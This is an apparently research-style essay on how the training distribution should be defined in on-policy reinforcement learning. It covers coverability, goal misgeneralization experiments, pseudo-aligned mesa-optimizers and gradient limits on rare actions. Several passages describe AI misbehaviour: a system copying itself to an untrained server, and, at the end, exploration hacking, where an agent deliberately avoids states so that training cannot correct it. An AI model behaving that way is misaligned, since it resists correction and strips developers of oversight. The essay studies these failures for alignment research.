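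*Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proposes a more refined measure with the same limitation. It measures how well a collection of policies covers an environment, with a parameter ε that discounts states that are very hard to reach. With ε = 0.001, a collection that never entered the room behind the jammed door would receive an extra penalty of at most 0.001. But the discount applies only to states that every policy is unlikely to reach.

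Wu and colleagues apply their threshold to one model at a time, counting a question as accessible to a model if the model answers it correctly with probability above ε. The threshold excludes a great deal. The probability is summed over all correct answers to the question, so no single text has to exceed ε on its own. But if the model is the final one from training, this definition is a version of the final-policy distribution and no longer concerns what other policies could reach.

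Restricting the class of policies is more promising. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies the spanning capacity of a policy class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the class can reach at any one step in a deterministic environment. It equals the highest coverability that the class can have in any environment. With A actions and H steps, it can be as high as Aᴴ, but for some classes it is far lower. Suppose there are two actions, and each policy in the class takes the first action everywhere except in one state. The spanning capacity is then H + 1, which for H = 1,000 is 1,001, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for the class of all policies.

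Neural networks have no such neat restriction. One realistic option is to count all policies within a certain KL divergence of the initial policy, since training often penalizes that divergence. In the hall, the final policy has a divergence of about 0.64 from the first-phase policy, so the limit must be at least that high to include the final policy. The table shows the highest probability that any policy in each class gives to each room.

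| Policies that count | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D | Coverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Those within 0.64 of the first-phase policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.063 | 0 | 2.04 |
| The four used in training | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0 | 1.49 |

Even with the tightest KL limit that includes the final policy, Room C passes the 5% threshold. KL divergence is averaged over the new policy's actions, so a policy can make a very rare action fairly common while the divergence stays moderate. Counting only the four policies used in training would exclude Room C, but the definition would then depend on the training run, as the training mixture does.

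A limit on the training budget would exclude states that are possible but very unlikely. If an outcome has probability p on each attempt, the probability of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Wu and colleagues use this formula to show that n samples rarely include a success whose probability is far below 1/n. Room C has a one-in-a-million chance of being visited in each episode, so the probability of at least one visit in 100,000 episodes is about 9.5%.

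Some evidence suggests that this practical reachability matters more than nominal reachability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could learn to produce a target quotation when rewarded only for success. Models that almost never produced it before training, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, failed to learn it.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions that a trained model solved were ones that its base model had never solved. Heavy sampling before training would therefore have predicted fairly well which questions these models could solve afterward, though it would also have included some that they could no longer solve. One trained model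 solved 48 questions that its base model had not, but failed on 175 that its base model had solved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since with n attempts per question, a model whose success probability is near 1/n may solve a question in one set of samples and miss it in the next.

However, a budget cannot be applied to the initial policy alone, because training changes the policy as it uses the budget. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) emphasizes that the learner's current coverage governs its progress, and that the initial model's coverage is only the starting point. Suppose a correct answer requires ten choices in a row, each with an initial probability of 0.1. The initial policy would get all ten right once in ten billion attempts, on average. Training could raise the probabilities one by one and reach the full answer fairly quickly if each correct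 choice earned a reward, but it would almost certainly never find the answer if only the full answer earned one. The states that training can reach within a budget therefore depend on the rewards and the algorithm as well as on the initial model.

There is no general rule for calculating them yet. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage is necessary for a simpler method, which samples many answers and keeps the best, but does not establish the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning requires. A budget also makes the reachable set depend on the length of training, so a developer could no longer identify the reachable states from the environment alone. In ten million episodes, for instance, the agent would almost certainly find Room C.

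## What each definition implies for judging a learned goal

Suppose a developer places the trained agent in Room B and it pursues the wrong goal there. If Room B is in the training distribution, the agent has failed at something it trained on. If not, it learned a goal that worked in training but is wrong in Room B. The definition of the training distribution therefore determines which fault the developer has found, and the two faults have different remedies.

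### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues discuss mesa-optimizers, learned models that search for whatever scores highest on an internal objective. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if that objective robustly agrees with the training objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree reliably only on past training data and may diverge on "possible future data", whether from testing, deployment or further training.

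In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. A later maze has blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If the agent goes to the door, it is robustly aligned in this respect, and if it goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned. It might also wander about, which would be a different kind of failure.

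With on-policy training, these definitions seem to lead to an awkward conclusion:

1. Whether an agent is pseudo-aligned depends on what counts as past training data.
2. In on-policy training, those data depend on which policies the learner followed and on which of them one counts.
3. The same agent can therefore be pseudo-aligned under one definition of the training distribution and not under another.

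Suppose each room in the hall contains a coin, which earns the reward, and a red lamp, which earns nothing. The agent's learned objective is to reach the lamp. In three rooms the coin lies under the lamp, so the agent collects it anyway, but in the other room they are at opposite ends. The table gives the verdict for each choice of that room, using the 5% threshold.

| Room where coin and lamp are apart | Final policy | Training mixture | Reachable states |
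|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails on training data | Fails on training data | Fails on training data |
| B | Pseudo-aligned | Fails on training data | Fails on training data |
| C | Pseudo-aligned | Pseudo-aligned | Fails on training data |
| D | Pseudo-aligned | Pseudo-aligned | Pseudo-aligned |

The conclusion holds for Rooms B and C, but its scope is limited. If the list of possible future situations stays the same, changing the definition of the training distribution can only move an agent between "pseudo-aligned" and "fails on training data". "Robustly aligned" does not appear in the table because robust alignment does not depend on past data. The practical danger is that a developer who tested only in-distribution rooms would miss a fault in Room B under the final-policy definition, though they would catch it under the mixture.

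The phrase "past training data" also fits some candidate definitions better than others. Room C can hardly be part of that data if the agent never entered it, so anyone who uses reachable states is changing the definition. Hubinger and colleagues also refer to "the training distribution" in the same passage, and with a fixed dataset the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

The second premise also has limits. In the maze example, the environment makes the doors red, and no policy could have changed their colour, so all three candidate definitions put blue doors outside the training distribution. The choice of definition matters only if the agent's behaviour affects how often it meets the situation in question.

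### Two agents with identical weights

Imagine two agents with exactly the same weights. The first trained through the four phases in the hall and entered Room B 19,000 times. The second opened door A almost every time from the start, never entered Room B, and arrived at the same weights by coincidence. Both now open door B in 1% of episodes, and both go to the lamp when the coin is at the other end of the room. (The first agent could do this despite all its visits if later training had overwritten what it learned there.)

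Under the final-policy definition, both agents are pseudo-aligned. Under the reachable-states definition, both fail on training data, since either could have opened door B. The agents differ only under the mixture definition, where the one that visited Room B fails on its training data and the one that never did is pseudo-aligned.

These two agents have the same probability of every action in every situation, so a user has no reason to prefer either, and it would be odd if one were more dangerous than the other. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a mesa-optimizer's objective depends entirely on its internal workings, which are identical here. An agent's history should therefore not affect whether it has the right objective.

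Explaining the fault does require knowing the agent's history. For the agent that visited Room B, the developer should look for whatever overwrote the earlier learning. For the other agent, the obvious remedy is to send it into Room B. History is also useful evidence about an agent's goals when nobody can reliably read them from its weights.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how training history shapes goals. They trained 108 agents with PPO to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one training stage of 3 million steps, and the other 96 had a second stage of the same length, usually with a different goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

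The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

Neither the final-policy distribution nor the mixture captures all of this. Agents with the same second stage had different preferences if their first stages differed, and reversing two equally long stages changes the order of the data but leaves the mixture roughly the same. However, earlier training influences an agent only through its weights, so the results do not imply that two agents with identical weights could have different goals. The experiments also differ from the hall example because the researchers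 changed the goal between stages, whereas in the hall the agent's own choices change the data.

### Changes in the environment

The first experiments on this kind of failure changed the environment, which avoided having to define the training distribution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) assume that some aspect of the environment differs at test time. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent then earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal, while still acting capably. Their formal test is whether the agent's path is more probable for something pursuing a goal than for a policy with no particular goal.

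Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. No action in the game moves the coin, so the new levels were out of distribution under all three candidate definitions.

The definitions also agree, though less obviously, about the Keys and Chests experiment, in which the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and one chest, so chests outnumber keys throughout every training episode, whatever the agent does. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for.

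CoinRun also shows a weakness of probability thresholds. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization. With a 5% threshold, levels with a randomly placed coin would still count as out of distribution, even though training on them had largely corrected the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues mention that policy updates shift the training distribution in online reinforcement learning, but their definition does not use this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also treats the shift as a change in the environment. It represents a change of distribution as an intervention on variables in a causal diagram, such as a wind gauge that jams and always shows "no wind". The developers have a set of distributions available for training, and the agent's policy is a separate part of the model. Two agents could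 therefore have the same training distributions even if only one of them had entered Room B.

### Monsters and trees

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) include distribution shifts that the agent itself causes. They define a reinforcement learner's training dataset as the inputs used to compute its losses and gradients. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the test setting but behaves as if it had a different one. They infer goals from behaviour and do not assume that the agent searches for ways to satisfy an internal objective.

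The monster gridworld is a 14 by 14 board with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns 1 point. Colliding with a monster costs 1 point unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy focuses on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying every monster, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The rules and starting boards were the same throughout, so only the episode length could differ between training and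 testing.

In the tree gridworld, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. The board holds up to ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears depends on the number n still standing:

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance is about 22% with five trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy therefore leaves some trees standing. The agent learns continually on a board that is never reset.

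At first the agent acted at random and seldom chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose to a peak. It then cleared most of the boards completely and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and it settled into a sustainable pattern, usually with six to nine trees standing. Shah and colleagues describe the agent at the peak as having a misgeneralized goal. For this analysis, they count all the agent's past experience at a given moment as its training data. At the peak, all of that experience was compatible with chopping as fast as possible, because the agent had always chopped too slowly to do harm.

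The three candidates classify these cases differently:

| Situation | Final policy | Training mixture | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun level with the coin moved | Out | Out | Out |
| Board without monsters, after training on 25 steps | Out for 25-step episodes, in for 200-step episodes | Out | Depends on whether the 25-step limit applies |
| Board without trees, at the peak of reward | In | Out | In |

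In the monsters example, the final-policy distribution depends on the length of the episodes used to measure it. It describes deployment, which was the main argument for using it, only if it is measured over deployment-length episodes, and those include boards on which the agent never trained. Reachability can also depend on episode length. A policy can easily clear the board in 200 steps, but if the 25-step limit counts as part of the environment, whether a cleared board counts as reachable depends on how often a policy devoted to destroying monsters could finish in time.

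In the tree example, if the policy at the peak had stopped learning and kept running, it would have cleared the board and then spent nearly all its time waiting for a tree to appear. Empty boards are therefore in-distribution for that policy, even though it hasn't yet learned anything about them. They are also in-distribution under the third candidate, because a policy that always chops can reach an empty board from the start.

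Only the mixture puts all three situations outside the training distribution, as Shah and colleagues' account requires. This supports using the mixture to decide whether a failure is one of generalization. But the mixture has to end at a particular time, because after the collapse, empty boards make up a large part of the agent's experience.

### Learning without a deployment stage

The tree agent never stops learning, so it has no separate deployment stage. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such a system can have an inner alignment problem, which is a mismatch between the learned objective and the training objective. (Outer alignment is the problem of matching the training objective to what the designers want.)

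On one view, inner alignment needs no fixed line between training and deployment. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post accompanying work by Shah and colleagues, adopts an argument it credits to Evan Hubinger: whenever a system acts, that moment can count as the test and everything before it as training. Removing the deployment stage doesn't change the training loop, so the system can still learn the same wrong objectives. Later updates help only if the damage is reversible and the system still receives them. The post's example is a system that copies itself to a server where it gets no further training.

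The opposing view is that inner alignment problems arise because a system fixes its parameters before it has all the relevant information. On this view, the test is whether a problem would disappear if all the parameters were optimized completely before every action. If it would, it came from using old parameters in a new situation and was an inner alignment problem. If it would remain, the fault is in the objective.

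Both sides accept that if a policy were optimal for its training objective, any remaining fault would be an outer alignment problem. They disagree about how much this ideal case matters for a real learner, which updates its parameters gradually and always acts on what it has learned so far.

The tree example suggests that the proposed test needs to specify what "optimizing completely" means. If it means finding the policy with the highest true long-run reward, the agent would chop sustainably and the problem would disappear. If it means finding the policy that best fits all past data, the problem could remain, because data from boards with about ten trees contain little information about what happens when only one is left. The test was meant to avoid distinguishing training from deployment, but its result depends on which data the optimization uses.

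One commenter on the post objects that the tree agent lacked capability rather than having the wrong goal, since it learned from a single collapse and then succeeded. But its recovery depended on a one-in-a-million chance of a new tree appearing. When Shah and colleagues set that chance to zero, the agent still cleared the board and could never recover. They also list chopping at a given speed among the agent's capabilities, so in their view it could have chopped more slowly. The objection is stronger against calling this a serious alignment failure, because the agent was a simple learner with no information about slow regrowth, and a more capable one might have anticipated the collapse.

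### Training where the agent falls furthest short

If rare situations decide which goal an agent learns, a developer can try to make them more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) does this by changing which levels of a game the agent trains on. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could perfectly pursue a proxy, such as "go to the corner", and still do badly at the true goal, such as "go to the cheese". The share of distinguishing levels in training is α.

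With returns between 0 and 1, an agent that fails completely in every distinguishing level loses at most α in average training return. If training can only find policies within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it may settle on a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, with α and ε both at 0.01, such a policy could lose only 0.01 in training but more than 0.8 in deployment, if every deployment level is distinguishing and pursuing the proxy lowers the return by that much in each. This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is.

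The alternative is to minimize the maximum expected regret, where regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own return. An adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle have zero regret in every level. If a policy's maximum expected regret is within ε of zero, its expected return is at most ε below the best possible on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment. The proof requires that the developer can train in the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there.

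This guarantee covers every level in a set the developer has specified, whether or not the agent visited it, so it is closest to robust alignment over a stated range of situations. However, it applies to return, not to the objective inside the network.

The researchers tested the idea in three gridworlds, with α between 0.00001 and 0.1. All methods updated the policy with PPO and differed in how they chose levels:

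- Domain randomization sampled levels from the fixed training distribution.
- PLR⊥ kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those.
- ACCEL did the same but also made small random edits to stored levels to create similar ones.

With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the gridworlds and 1% in the third. In the gridworld with cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, while domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the highest possible return exactly, resisting misgeneralization in all three gridworlds at every positive α tested, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

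Developers usually can't calculate the highest possible return, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the best return the agent had achieved in a level. This worked badly in their version of Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. The estimated regret was therefore small, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. If distinguishing levels never came up, the regret-based methods could not add them unless ACCEL's edits created them.

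To address this weakness, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose a new approximation of regret, based on negative advantages, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. It identified challenging levels better than earlier approximations and, combined with a new way of generating levels, outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. This may help with goal misgeneralization, but a level can be challenging without separating the proxy from the true goal.

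Regret also doesn't measure how harmful a failure is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparisons with the best possible performance cannot separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing performance with two other values instead. The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and performance below it is harmful. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is typically far below the baseline. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

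In the cheese gridworlds, a mouse that stands still and a mouse that runs to an empty corner both earn nothing, so they have the same regret, although only the second is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the tree gridworld, an idle agent would also earn nothing but would leave ten trees standing, while the agent at its peak earned a good reward and was about to destroy the trees.

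## How exploration limits what training can correct

In regret-based methods, an algorithm chooses the levels on which the agent trains, but in ordinary on-policy training, the agent's own action probabilities determine where it trains and how much each reward counts. An agent that rarely enters Room C therefore gets very little correction for what it does there, however bad its mistakes.

### The gradient for a rare action

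Suppose the policy has one parameter θ for each door and turns the parameters into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does for its tokens:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

The expected reward is J = Σₐ π(a) × r(a), where r(a) is the reward behind door a. Raising θ_C raises the probability of door C at the rate π(C) × (1 − π(C)) and lowers the probability of every other door a at the rate π(C) × π(a). The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

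∂J/∂θ_C = π(C) × [r(C) − Σₐ π(a) × r(a)] = π(C) × (r(C) − J)

If Room C holds a reward of 10 and the policy's average reward is 1, this comes to 0.000001 × (10 − 1), or 0.000009. If the agent opened the door in 10% of episodes, with the same reward and average, it would be 0.1 × 9, or 0.9.

A learner that estimates the gradient from samples gets 0.000009 only on average. One visit to Room C would produce a large update, and episodes without a visit provide no information about the reward there. With an expected 0.1 visits per run, the learner never visits the room in about nine runs out of ten.

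In an environment with many states, the gradient also depends on the state's visitation probability, d^π(s). In their work on the theory of policy gradient methods, Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient for action a in state s is proportional to d^π(s) × π(a | s) × A^π(s, a). Suppose the agent in Room C goes to the lamp, which earns nothing, with probability 0.99, and to the coin, which earns 1, with probability 0.01. The advantage of going to the coin is 0.99. Since d^π for Room C is 0.000001, the gradient is about 0.000001 × 0.01 × 0.99, or roughly one hundred-millionth. The same mistake in Room A would produce a gradient about a million times larger.

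The formula is the same whether the probability of door C is low by accident or because the policy avoids the door deliberately.

### What convergence proofs require of the start states

Agarwal and colleagues measure how badly a learner's start states cover the states that matter. Their distribution mismatch coefficient is

D = max over s of d^π*(s) / μ(s)

where π* is usually an optimal policy and μ is the distribution of start states in training. As Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, points out, D is finite only if μ gives some probability to every state that π* visits. If μ is uniform, D is at most the number of states.

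In the hall, the best policy always opens door C, but no episode starts in Room C, so D is infinite. The best policy spends half its steps in Room C, so D would be about 5 if the developer started 10% of episodes in each of Rooms A, B and C.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly, the number of updates needed grows at most with the square of D. Xiao later improved other parts of this bound but kept the square. For the softmax form, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy if every state has a positive start probability. They give no rate and leave open whether it does so without that condition. All these results assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state.

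A similar ratio can compare a policy with the data that a run collected. A policy that always opens door C enters Room C in every episode, while the training mixture enters it in one episode in a million, so the ratio is about one million. With the best possible data, the largest ratio would be 3, the hall's coverability. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that low coverability allows efficient learning even when rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, provided that the learner explores optimistically and its function classes are rich enough. The hall is thus easy to explore, and the ratio of one million comes from how this agent behaved.

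### Vanishing gradients and exponential time

Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of H + 2 states to show why the proofs need some such condition. The agent starts at one end, and the only reward is at the other. Each state offers four actions, of which one leads towards the reward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, and γ is H/(H + 1), the size of the gradient is at most

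(1/3)^(H/4)

With H = 600, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's expected return is at least 75 below the best possible. On long chains, many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature also fail to improve the policy much.

This bound applies to exact gradients. A learner that estimated the gradient from sampled rollouts would almost always get zero, because so few rollouts would reach the reward. A developer who saw only the gradient could think the run had finished learning, since the gradient also vanishes when a policy is nearly optimal.

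Methods that seek out unfamiliar states, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. PC-PG's success in the two corridors, where plain PPO failed, is consistent with this.

Starting episodes everywhere would remove the mismatch, but the softmax gradient would still contain the probability of the action. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how much damage this factor can do. They give the learner exact gradients, a uniform distribution of start states and a policy that begins with equal probabilities for all actions. They then construct an environment with at most three actions per state in which the learner needs at least

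(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to come within 0.07 of the best average value. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead rewards matter.

The environment is a chain in which the best action in one state leads to more reward only after the policy has learned what to do in others. Until then the action looks bad, so training lowers its probability, and the lower the probability falls, the longer it takes to recover. If the policy needs t updates to learn the best action in one main state, it needs at least roughly t^1.5 updates for the main state two places later. For example, if one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This is a worst case, and ordinary tasks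 may be far easier.

The natural policy gradient, on which PPO is loosely based, avoids the problem, at least with exact calculations. It rescales the update so that both probabilities cancel out and each parameter changes in proportion to the advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the mismatch.

In the hall, if all rooms except C give a reward of 1 and the step size is 1, ordinary softmax ascent needs about 56,000 exact updates to raise the probability of door C to one half, while the natural policy gradient needs two. But its updates require the advantage of door C, and a learner that has never opened the door has no data from which to estimate it. The natural policy gradient therefore speeds up learning after the first visit but does not make that visit more likely.

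### Rare successes in language models

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly with probability 0.0001, and training samples 16 answers at a time. The probability that a group contains at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. All other groups give no reward signal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, and at that rate 10,000 such questions would yield about 26 groups with a correct answer. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) notes that the parameters never change if no question in the run produces a success.

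Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a limit of this kind for a simplified language model with fixed internal features. The number of reward checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives the correct answer. When the base model does little better than random guessing on a question, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, so training may need exponentially many checks.

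Rewarding each correct token greatly reduces the number of checks needed, which then grows only linearly with length. In the earlier example of ten choices in a row, each right with probability 0.1, checking every choice reduces the number from on the order of ten billion to about 10 × 10, or 100, ignoring the theorem's other factors.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about how much these limits restrict training in practice. Some hold that reinforcement learning only sharpens a language model, meaning that it raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce. Others have found that it can add abilities. Most studies test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If training only sharpens, the trained model should score higher at k = 1, and the base model should catch up as k grows.

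*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version on pass@128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

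Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy did not close the gap between them. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger teacher's solutions beat its base model at every k, the number of samples per problem.

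The newest evidence on this side covers more kinds of models and tasks. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from, sampling eight answers per problem. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and "reach". Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

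Eight attempts is a lenient test of novelty, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time still fails all eight attempts about 66% of the time. Such limited reach, even on a lenient test, is fairly strong evidence for sharpening in these models. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) extended the comparison to tasks that require tools, with 14 pairs of models and up to 128 attempts per task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, post-training one base model with 31 billion parameters raised the share of tasks it always solved from 0% to 26.0%. The share it sometimes solved fell from 87.6% to 30.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. Further training on the tasks it never solved would seldom produce a reward signal.

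Two features of this study weaken the case against reinforcement learning in particular. The base models used a scaffold that accepted looser tool calls, while the post-trained models, which did worse with that scaffold, used the standard set-up. The developers also have not fully disclosed their training recipes, which may include supervised fine-tuning as well. In a smaller test in *What Broke & Why*, the base model also solved more problems when both models had 64 attempts, but a set of only 30 problems is weak evidence.

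Evidence for new abilities comes mostly from tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts each, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if training made no difference. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is more convincing, because the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed and missed only one that it solved.

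*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in a search agent, whose best result in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen, though the base model might still catch up with hundreds of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started from programming tasks that the base model had never solved in any of its samples. Rewarding only programs that passed every test gave no signal, so training first rewarded the share of tests passed. Once a few programs passed every test, training switched to the stricter reward, and the success rate eventually rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

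A controlled experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) helps explain why the results differ. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The test problems combined both operations in sequences of two to four steps. Some models first saw examples of such combinations. All models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. Every model in the table could perform each operation perfectly by itself.

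| Model | Combined examples seen first | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |

Before training, the Gemma model had solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once. Its improvement therefore counts as a new ability when measured on the test problems, but as the amplification of a rare success when measured on the training prompts. Neither Qwen model without combined examples improved.

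Other work also ties the answer to the state of the base model:

- *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only if pre-training had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pre-trained models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32.
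- In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ordinary training changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average. Adding a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems per round raised it by 9.8 points over the base models.

The length of training may matter too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a prolonged training run that kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others. The sharpening studies above used models with at most 35 billion parameters, so they don't show what much larger and longer runs achieve. On both views, training needs some reward to start from, which can be a rare full success, credit for partial success or a teacher's example.

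### Changes without visits

In the derivation for the hall, each door had its own parameter. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update from Room A can change what the agent would do in Room C, even if the agent never visits Room C and gets no direct correction there.

Suppose the coin and the lamp are apart in both rooms, and the agent's preference for the lamp in each room is the sum of a shared parameter w and a parameter for that room. With a preference of x, the agent goes to the lamp with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At first w is 2 and the room parameters are 0, so the agent goes to the lamp 88% of the time in either room. It then trains only in Room A until its preference there is −2. The shared parameter and Room A's parameter have the same gradient, so each falls by 2.

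| | Shared parameter | Room parameter | Probability of going to the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms, before | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Room A, after | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Room C, after | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Half of the change in preference carried over to Room C, which the agent never entered. If the lamp earned the reward in Room C, the same update would have made the agent worse there, and the agent would have received no reward from that room to reverse the change.

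The Gemma model in Qu's experiment shows that transfer can help. It had solved only six training prompts beforehand but ended up solving about half of the test problems, none of which it had trained on. Yang cites a more extreme finding, that training on a single example can recover most of the gain from a full dataset.

However, transfer is not reliable. Zhai and colleagues' model still scored 84 out of 100 in mathematics after training on search questions, solving three new problems but failing three it had solved before. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate on the first problem fell during training on the second and partly recovered during training on the third. A model half that size got worse at the problem it was training on, falling from 10 correct answers out of 16 to none.

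## How a policy can exploit its control over exploration

An agent might deliberately avoid door C so that training doesn't correct what it does in Room C. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define it in *Exploration Hacking* as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training.

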